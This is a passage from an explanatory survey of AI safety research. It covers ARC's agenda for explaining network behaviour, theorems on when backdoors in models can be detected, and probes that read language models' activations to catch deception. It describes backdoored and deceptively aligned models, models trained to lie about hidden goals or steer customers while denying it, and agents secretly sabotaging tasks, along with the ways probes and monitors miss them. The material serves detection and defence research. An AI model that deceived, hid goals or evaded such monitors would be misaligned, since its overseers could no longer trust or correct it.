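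For networks in general, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has considered using a compressed description of the weights as the explanation. Anything unusual about a network should allow a shorter description of it, and whatever remains after the best compression should behave like a random case, which the existing methods might handle. ARC now says this doesn't work quite as first stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the structure that matters might then be in the scrambled result.

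Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned board games only by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning method and the random seed determines all of its weights, so in one sense that program describes the network completely. But it is useless for quick predictions, because using it requires repeating the training. Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. In his June 2026 review of ARC's work, he wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about structure, and that continued failure to solve simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

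Other work in 2026 has extended the base case. The Alignment Research Center published fairly general methods for estimating averages of random products and launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms for random networks. *ARC's research agenda*, a critical assessment from outside the organisation, calls the result on random networks the "one concrete result".

### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's replies

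Matolcsi published his criticisms in 2025, after more than a year at ARC. He doubted the no-coincidence principle, and his best potential counterexample was the Hadamard conjecture. It states that whenever n is a multiple of 4, there is an n-by-n table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for why it should be. The principle therefore committed ARC to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed, which Matolcsi called an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

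Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and no analysis of the weights will reveal why a man of that name became president. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it also takes as given that "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to", it will never show that a model is behaving well for bad reasons. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

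Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It used to think it might have to take some facts about computation as given, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation. For example, it should be possible to deduce how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen, more accurately than by playing out the same number of games. ARC would take as given only facts about the outside world, learned from data, and would prefer simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The claim that a certain model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not adopt it.

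Winer defends the same division for a different reason. Training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the outside world in this way unless someone has tampered with the data. Sampling is therefore a safe way to learn about the world, but not about the model.

This is an improvement because it replaces a vague boundary with a fairly clear one. Christiano points out that it also prevents ARC from dismissing a purely computational system's behaviour as a brute fact if it fails to explain it. But ARC has spent little time on how to handle real data. One of its researchers had already conceded to Matolcsi in 2025 that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the question, since any model that poses a serious risk will have learned from such data.

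Matolcsi also worried that the search for explanations might put its effort in the wrong place. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its effort rediscovering Newton's law of gravity, which isn't in the model, and never reach the part of the model that plans a deception.

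Christiano answered that the current plan no longer requires this choice. The explanation covers the structure that training has put into the model, and E builds it as that structure forms, regardless of what questions people ask later. A network with a trillion weights would get one explanation about as large as the network. The estimator would handle unstructured details by spending more time on them, and a very specific question might need additional advice. He accepts that deciding which facts about the data to record still poses a similar problem.

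Matolcsi and Christiano were closer on two other points. Matolcsi asked how an explanation could cover a model that relies on a Python interpreter, the internet or other people. Christiano would represent facts about these tools as flexibly as machine learning represents other facts, and would judge them by how well they predict. Matolcsi also warned that if an AI system builds another AI system, "it wants to do the job and is competent" is a dangerous explanation of why the second one succeeds. Christiano agreed, and said that ARC's methods don't guarantee that an aligned system's successors will be aligned.

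Most of these replies describe what an explanation would have to be like without showing that anyone can produce one. Christiano said the replies make the agenda look more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps, where researchers can test it sooner. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond in detail.

### How likely they think success is

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable for neural networks at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for models trained on real-world data and using them to answer questions that sampling can't. Matolcsi put the chance that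 the full plan works at roughly zero, while admitting that this might sound overconfident.

So the person most confident that explanations exist thinks the attempt to find and use them has about a one in ten chance of succeeding. He thinks the attempt is worthwhile because he expects success to be very beneficial and because, if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

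## Detecting backdoors with unlimited and with limited computation

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in one setting, a defender with unlimited time can nearly always detect a backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a defender limited to polynomial time can do no better than guess in the same setting.

Here, a backdoor is a modification that changes a model's output on one input, the trigger, and on almost no others. The defender receives a model and one suspect input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, without a suspect input, some backdoors are undetectable even to a defender who has all the weights and unlimited computing time.

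### The game

A model here is a function that reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1. It belongs to a known class, such as all circuits up to a certain size. The game has five moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but a random input may have at most a probability ε of being one where the two differ.
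4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives, which is either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*.
5. The defender, who can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs, accepts or rejects. Accepting wins if the function is f, and rejecting wins if it is f*.

If the attacker has no valid f* to choose, the defender wins the second case automatically. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

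The trigger must be random because otherwise nothing distinguishes the original function from the backdoored one. An attacker could take any two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original.

The order of the moves also matters. Take the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker sees x* before choosing f, it can choose an f that outputs 1 only on x* and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. In both cases the defender sees a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated suspect input, so no defender can do better than guess. In effect, the attacker has removed a backdoor instead of adding one. If the attacker has to choose f first, f almost always outputs 0 on a random x*, so f* has to be the function that outputs 1 there. The defender can then reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the suspect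 input, and will almost never lose.

### Voting on what the original function would have done

The best a defender with unlimited time can do depends on ε and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Straight-line classifiers in the plane have VC dimension 3, because a line can separate three points (not all in a row) in all eight ways, but no four points can be separated in all sixteen. The functions that output 1 on exactly one input have VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs.

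Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, the best possible confidence is the larger of ½ and 1 − Θ(dε), where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Their proof shows that some method always achieves at least 1 − 15dε, and that no method can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε.

If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time, and no defender can guarantee winning more than 99.95% of the time. If d stays the same but ε is one in a thousand, an attacker can limit any defender's win rate to about 50%.

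The defender's method is to predict what the original function would output on the suspect input, and compare the prediction with what the given function does output. With the same numbers, it works like this:

1. Run the given function on 200,000 random inputs and record the outputs.
2. Using only these records, predict the output on the suspect input. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published an algorithm in 1994 that does this with an error rate of at most 0.5% here.
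3. Repeat both steps 2,000 times with new random inputs.
4. Reject if most of the predictions differ from the given function's actual output.

Using more inputs in step 1 improves the predictions but raises the chance that f* differs from f on one of those inputs, which could make a prediction wrong. With 200,000 inputs this chance is at most 20%, so predictions made wrong in this way are very unlikely to form a majority. The method rejects a clean function at most 1% of the time and misses a trigger at most about 2% of the time, for an average error rate of at most about 1.5%.

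Rarer backdoors are easier to detect with this method, because the defender can safely use more inputs. If ε is one in a billion, the method fails at most about 0.0015% of the time. Random testing is less likely to find rarer backdoors, because the tester doesn't start with a suspect input.

The limit of 99.95% comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes 1,000 inputs on which the class can produce every pattern, gives 999 of them a probability of one in a million each, and puts the remaining probability on the last. The original function has a random pattern of outputs on the 999. If the trigger is one of them, which happens about 0.1% of the time, the attacker flips only the output there. The result is another random pattern, so the defender can only guess.

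A detector that scores well in the game may still be impractical, because the trigger appears half the time there. In deployment, triggers are rare, so nearly all the alarms could be false.

Unlike the proof of the theorem about graph minors, this proof is constructive, since it specifies the detector. But the 1994 prediction algorithm that the detector uses takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also give a method that picks a random function from the class, strongly favouring those close to the given one, instead of learning a new function from samples. It then compares the two functions' outputs on the suspect input. Its guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor, but they give no fast way to pick the function.

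### Adding a time limit

A class is efficiently defendable if some method achieves any desired confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, provided that ε is small enough. This condition is needed because even unlimited time doesn't help when ε is large.

Every efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") class is efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm, given random examples of any function in the class, produces a close approximation with high probability. Such an algorithm can replace the slow one in step 2 of the voting method, which makes the defence efficient.

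The converse is false. Consider 2ⁿ functions, each with an independent random table of outputs. Almost certainly, any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* and the defender can accept everything. But no fast algorithm can learn a random table from examples. In a less trivial version, each function may also have one listed exception, where the attacker can put a backdoor. The defender then checks whether the suspect input is the exception.

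These examples are artificial, and they need either tables of exponential size or a shared source of random answers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a central theoretical challenge is to find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

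Polynomial-size circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. If secure obfuscation is possible and there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then for these circuits no polynomial-time method can win the game noticeably more than half the time, even when f* differs from f only on the trigger.

Circuits with 300-bit inputs and million-bit descriptions show how large the gap is. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such circuits, and producing every pattern of outputs on d inputs takes 2ᵈ functions, so the VC dimension is at most a million. If inputs are drawn uniformly, a backdoor on a single input has ε = 2⁻³⁰⁰. A defender with unlimited time therefore loses with probability below 10⁻⁸³. For a polynomial-time defender, the probability of losing approaches one half as n grows.

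So for this class, statement (a) about detectors is true and statement (b) is false. Each backdoored circuit has a tiny, fast and perfect detector, which stores x* and checks whether the input matches it, but no efficient procedure can find that detector from the circuit. Benton's worry about discriminators is therefore justified for this class.

The negative result needs an unproved assumption. If P = NP, polynomial-size circuits are efficiently learnable, and so efficiently defendable. An unconditional proof that no efficient defence exists would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

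### A fast detector for decision trees

A decision tree computes its output by checking one input bit at a time. It starts at the root, goes left if the bit there is 0 and right if it is 1, and continues until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The size of a tree is its number of leaves.

When all inputs are equally likely, Christiano and colleagues give a simple detector for polynomial-size decision trees. It runs the tree on the suspect input, counts how many different bits the tree checks on the way to the leaf, and rejects the input if the count is too high.

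Suppose that trees have at most 1,000 leaves and that ε is one in ten billion. The detector rejects when the count is 17 or more. It works for two reasons:

- It rarely rejects a clean tree. A random input reaches a particular leaf that is 17 checks deep with probability 2⁻¹⁷. There are at most 1,000 leaves, so the chance of reaching any leaf at that depth or below is under 0.8%.
- It rarely misses a trigger. For the same reason, the original tree almost always sends x* to a leaf at most 16 checks deep. If the backdoored tree did so too, the two paths together would check at most 32 bits. At least one input in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, would then follow both paths. The trees would disagree on all those inputs, which is more than ε allows. So the backdoored tree must send x* to a deeper leaf, and the detector rejects it.

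This detector is of kind (c) in the earlier statements. Anyone can write it down, there is a proof that it works, and it takes about as long as running the tree once. By contrast, the voting method runs the given function 400 million times in the example with VC dimension 1,000. Christiano and colleagues call the tree detector "mechanistic" because it uses how the function computes its output. It relies on the idea that treating one rare input differently takes an unusually long series of checks.

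The guarantee depends on the inputs being uniformly distributed. If every input began with either 20 zeros or 20 ones, a leaf 20 checks deep could receive half of all inputs, and the detector would reject all of that half.

The idea does not extend easily to other kinds of function. Thomas Read found a backdoor in a logical formula that can't be detected by looking for a gate whose inputs form a pattern that rarely occurs. Let f output 1 when the last two bits are both 1, and let f* also output 1 when all the bits except the last are 1. The two differ on just one input. Written plainly, f* has a part that is almost never active, which reveals the backdoor. But Read rewrote f* as an equivalent formula in which every gate receives each pattern of inputs at least one time in eight. A detector might have to rewrite the formula before finding anything unusual.

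### Restricting the attacker, or skipping detection

Later results avoid the negative theorem by changing its assumptions. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can't write the model directly and can only add training examples, in which every input that meets a secret rule gets a malicious response. If training installs the rule, it must have learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover it. The attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

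Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule was that the number in a secret position is at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. On new inputs, the attackers' and defenders' models both did no better than chance, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

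This helps only defenders who have examples of the trigger. Kaneko also tried to get examples from an existing tool that searches a model for triggers. Those examples were enough when the rule required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but the approach mostly failed with ten. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts an old method for correcting faulty programs to remove backdoors without looking for them. Suppose the correct function is linear, so its value at an input x* equals its value at x* + u minus its value at u, for any u. The defender picks u at random, runs the model on x* + u and u instead of on x*, and subtracts the results. In arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock's, each of these two inputs is uniformly random. A backdoor that affects one input in a million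 therefore has at most a two-in-a-million chance of spoiling the answer, even if the attacker chose x*.

This result holds even when the attacker chooses the trigger, because the defender knows something about the correct answers, which breaks the symmetry between the original and the backdoored function. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions for answers that are close to linear functions, to polynomials, or to certain functions of bits that include small decision trees. Nobody has shown that the correct outputs of a language model have such a structure.

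These methods repair a model that was well behaved before someone tampered with it. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, study how to train such a model. For normally distributed data, they give an algorithm that learns classifiers whose output rarely changes when the input changes slightly. Its running time is polynomial for a fixed accuracy, but with 1,000 input coordinates and a permitted extra error of 10%, the bound is around 10³⁰⁰ steps even for very simple classifiers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. They write that robustness of this kind "remains far from reach" for large modern systems, and that the theory needed to guarantee it is even further behind.

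The order of the quantifiers matters for a related problem, inputs designed to fool a model that has no backdoor, because every attack might fail against some defence even if no single defence resists them all. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that every learnable classification task has either one attack that beats every defender with less than about the square root of the attacker's resources, or one defence that resists every attacker with less than about the square root of the defender's. Tasks with many valid answers may have neither when the gap in resources is slightly smaller. Under cryptographic assumptions, they also prove that a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can be stronger than any fixed published model. This supports checking inputs as they arrive, as the defender does in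 the backdoor game.

### Networks that come from ordinary training

ARC's interest in backdoors comes from an analogy to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can act against its developers later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the original function to a cooperative model and the backdoored function to a deceptive one. The trigger corresponds to a sign that training is over, and the attacker corresponds to the training process.

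The theorem about unlimited time at first seems to favour the defender. If ε were large compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, the deceptive model would misbehave often enough during training to be corrected. So any deception that survives should be rare enough for the voting method to work.

However, the method needs a discouragingly large number of inputs for large neural networks. A network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. With a billion parameters, a 98.5% guarantee requires an ε of one in a trillion, and each of the 2,000 predictions would use 200 billion inputs. ARC points out that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks, so a practical version might need far fewer inputs.

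A more serious problem is that a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about when it is safe to misbehave, so it isn't random. The voting method also trains new models, and whatever made the first model deceptive could make the new ones deceptive too. ARC therefore doubts that the method would carry over to deceptive models. It has more hope for mechanistic detectors, which might recognise the part of the computation where the model infers that training is over. The decision-tree detector is of this general type, but nobody has a comparable detector for neural networks that comes with a proof. Kaneko's result doesn't help much here either, because a model that becomes deceptive by itself has no labelled triggers in its training data.

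The negative theorem shows that an attacker can defeat any fast detector by using cryptography to construct the circuit, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces such circuits. ARC thinks training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but it takes a looser form of the threat seriously because people still can't interpret most of what trained networks compute. The defender may also have more information than the game allows. A defender who had the secret key used by the attacker in the proof could easily recognise the trigger, and a record of how the model was trained might help in a similar way.

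Some detectors already work well on backdoors that aren't hidden cryptographically. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that analyses a language model's weights directly, without needing examples of triggers. On models that had acquired backdoors through fine-tuning, it detected a median of 99.8% of uses of the backdoor, with few false alarms. This doesn't contradict the theorem about circuits, which concerns the worst case. But the 99.8% was measured on particular models, so it doesn't limit the miss rate for backdoors that arise in other ways.

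## Deception probes: detectors built without a proof

Several deception detectors exist as working code, though no theorem limits their errors. Most are probes, small programs that read a language model's internal activity while it answers. Statement (c) about detectors requires a particular program and a good reason to believe it works. Researchers have such programs, and they trust them because of how the probes performed in tests.

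### How a linear probe works

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model common in this research, has 8,192 of them per token at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

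To choose the weights and the constant b, researchers label answers as honest or deceptive and record the activations for each. The usual training method, logistic regression, converts a score s into a probability of deception, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 1.5 becomes 82%. It then adjusts the weights to bring the probabilities close to 1 for deceptive answers and 0 for honest ones. The finished probe needs only 8,192 multiplications per token, while the model needs about 70 billion.

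Users then pick a threshold and treat any higher score as an alarm. Recall is the share of deceptive answers that raise an alarm, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Researchers also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Whether deception must leave a readable trace

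There is a simple argument that a detector must exist for any model that lies knowingly. Such a model has to represent the truth somewhere, or it could not reliably avoid stating it. Its activations must also differ between lying and answering honestly, or it would behave the same way in both cases. So some function of the activations can detect lies by separating them from honest answers.

The argument doesn't cover deception that involves no knowledge. A stick insect misleads predators without representing anything about them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) suggests that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice has probably learned a similar reflex.

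The argument also doesn't show that different lies have anything in common. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just a table of stored responses. Some responses would be deceptive, but their locations in the table wouldn't reveal which ones, so a probe trained on some of the lies could not predict the others. Such a table would be impossibly large. A more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. The program may have no component for this tactic, because its search through possible moves finds each instance separately.

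They don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models. They also noted that models in 2025 had to write out any complicated deception in their reasoning text, which gave detectors something consistent to look for. But they expected that more capable models might not need to write it out.

Even if the lies do have something in common, it may be too hard to compute. In Shannon's theory of information, a message contains information about a fact if someone with unlimited computing power could use it to predict the fact. By that standard, the argument establishes almost nothing. A model computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain more information about whether it will lie than the input did.

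Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. They point out that an opponent's encrypted messages contain a great deal of Shannon information about the opponent's plans, although nobody without the key can use it. Their measure starts with a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(Y) be the smallest average error that any reader in V can achieve when it predicts Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) the smallest when it does see X, with error measured in bits. The usable information is the difference:

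I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's measure, but for a smaller family it can be much lower. Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1 at random, and the model is lying exactly when they differ. Together they contain one bit of information about lying. A linear probe can get none of it, because each activation on its own is unrelated to lying and the best weights are zero. A probe that can multiply the two activations gets the whole bit, because their product is −1 exactly when the model lies.

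Computation can therefore increase usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decrypting a text. This is why a probe may do better on a model's later layers than on its input, even though the later layers contain no more Shannon information.

High usable information still guarantees only that a good reader exists in the family, which is statement (a). The backdoored circuits in the previous section each had a tiny, perfect detector that no efficient procedure could find. Linear probes don't have this problem, because logistic regression finds the best weights efficiently given enough labelled examples, but the right labels are difficult to get.

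Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state a much broader existence assumption, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, given enough time and good enough explanations; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. The alternative is that models rely on "alien concepts", which affect their behaviour but no human could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true and leave it to others to define which systems it covers. They do argue that interpretability research can't succeed unless at least the weak form holds.

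The weak form would not be enough to detect deception, because the deception might be in the part nobody can understand. A probe doesn't require the principle, since it can work without anyone understanding what it responds to. But its users can then judge only from its test results whether it responds to deception or to something else.

### Probes that succeed on random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues found a similar problem with probing in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They trained probes on the activations of BERT, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then did the same with 20 copies of BERT that had random weights.

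Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but their advantage over the probes on random copies was not statistically significant at any layer. The test was weak, because with 20 copies a layer's probe could reach significance at the usual 5% level only by beating the probes on all of them. The advantage did grow in the later layers. For identifying parts of speech, it was significant in the middle layers.

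Probes can succeed on a random network because the network scrambles its input without erasing it. A review that contains the word "awful" still produces different activations from one that doesn't. Similarly, if researchers tell a model to lie, a probe may detect the instruction in the prompt, and it might do so equally well in a network that had learned nothing. A probe's accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a stricter test, under which activations represent a property only if the model also uses that information and if changing the activations can make the model mistake one case for another.

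### An honest reporter that training may not select

ARC's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains why labels may not be enough even when a good detector exists. In the earlier example of the diamond in a vault, suppose we train a second program, called a reporter, to answer questions about the diamond using the activations of the model that predicts the camera images. An honest reporter would answer from the model's information about the vault. Another possible reporter would predict what a person watching the cameras would believe and give that as its answer.

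Both reporters correctly answer every question that people can label correctly. If someone tampers with the cameras and fools the people who write the labels, the second reporter scores higher than the honest one. So training may produce the second reporter even if an honest one exists and is small and fast. ARC considered many ways to make training favour the honest reporter, and for each one could imagine a case where it would fail.

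Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without human labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It first removes the average difference between the two sets of activations, so that the probe can't simply detect which word was added. Let p₊ and p₋ be the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions being true. Training minimises the average of

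(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises the probe for giving both versions 0.5, which would not distinguish them. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about 4% more accurate than the models' own answers.

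Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that a probe can minimize this objective without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe can output 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms of the objective are zero and no probe can do better.

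The theorem allows any kind of probe, whereas a linear probe can use only properties readable from a weighted sum of the activations, but there are still many of these. When Farquhar and colleagues added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the method often found a probe for the added word rather than the answer to the question.

Labels can leave the same ambiguity. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. The true bit and the required answer always match with an ally and always differ with a rival, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either one.

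For example, one model always lied to rivals. A probe trained on its conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in its conversations with rivals, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, recovered the bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. Someone who took the first probe for a truth probe might have wrongly concluded that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

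In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but their AUROCs on conversations with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986. No test on honest conversations could have shown which probe to use. Training on both kinds of conversation solved the problem here because the experimenter knew the secret bit. This solution requires labelled examples of the model deceiving, which developers who suspect an unknown form of deception don't have. The game is also very simple, and the successful probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt.

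### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

The best-known deception probe comes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Each training example is an instruction to be honest or to deceive, followed by the opening words of a factual statement. The probe reads one layer of the model and scores an answer by averaging over its tokens. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag about 1% of ordinary, harmless answers, and reported a recall of at least 96%.

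Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless answers, instead of from each answer's average score. With the threshold corrected, recall on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The probe itself was the same, so a small calibration error had hidden most of its misses.

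A high AUROC can also hide them. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for false statements by AI agents that use software tools. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the agents' deceptive runs when set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when set to allow 1%. Halving the false alarms lost two thirds of the detections, so a smaller share of the alarms would be genuine. The combined detector, which also covered concealment and evasive answers, caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

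These agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed a replay of the agents' actions. The probe could therefore detect only what a reader could infer from the replay, not information present only in Gemini's own activations.

The strongest results so far come from probes trained on much more data. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should be able to recognize as false. Many contain an honest or dishonest answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. All four combinations occur, so a probe can't succeed by checking only whether the first answer was false. This deals with the kind of ambiguity Jayabahu found.

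They tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something harmful. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". Only steps from the start of the sabotage counted as positive, so a probe that merely detected the secret instructions would have raised false alarms on the earlier steps.

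On one set of 14 scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the agent's visible actions. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3. The most successful probes were nonlinear. One was a small neural network that combined activations from many tokens and six layers. Performance was still improving when the training data ran out.

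The 1% rate was exact only because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the honest steps in the test itself. A developer has to set the threshold before deployment, using data that may differ from what the agent does later. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

### Transfer to new kinds of deception

Many tests ask models to lie, but a dangerous model would have learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models to compare the two situations. One type treats every user as a woman. It uses the feminine form when it translates "I was very pleased" into French, but when asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. Its written reasoning shows that the denial is deliberately false.

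They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. The Apollo probe fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so part of the loss comes from the thresholds. They suited ordinary conversation but no longer separated lies from honest answers.

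Probes may also do well on one kind of deception and badly on another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of 2,000 probes, recommends a separate probe for each kind. On one dataset, choosing a probe to match the kind of deception raised the AUROC from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697. But matching requires knowing in advance what kind of deception to expect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. It attributes differences between the probes mainly to their training examples. Some examples mix lying with other features, and a probe may respond to those features instead.

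Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on hidden goals, using eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They compared a model's denial of a goal it had with its denial of a goal it didn't have. The text alone can't show which denial is a lie, because two models can give the same denial when only one is lying. Their probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, but only 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics. The researchers suggest that this model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it. After they gave it an example of its own behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

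Detecting deception may not have required access to the model's internals. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, then comparing how likely it was to admit or deny having lied, gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) likewise found that asking a censored model to classify its own answer worked well, although probes needed less compute.

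The probe's results on the eighth model depended heavily on the test conditions. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free service. When the prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false alarms. When the prompt identified a free user, it caught only 2%, no better than raising alarms at random.

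Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, and that this persona in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. The probe may then be right that the model isn't lying in that conversation. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would conclude that it had no hidden goal, and its business customers would still get the biased advice.

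### The shortage of true labels

All these figures depend on correctly labelling which answers were lies, and for a language model that requires deciding what it believes. Smith and colleagues treat a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour, and they show how hard this criterion is to apply.

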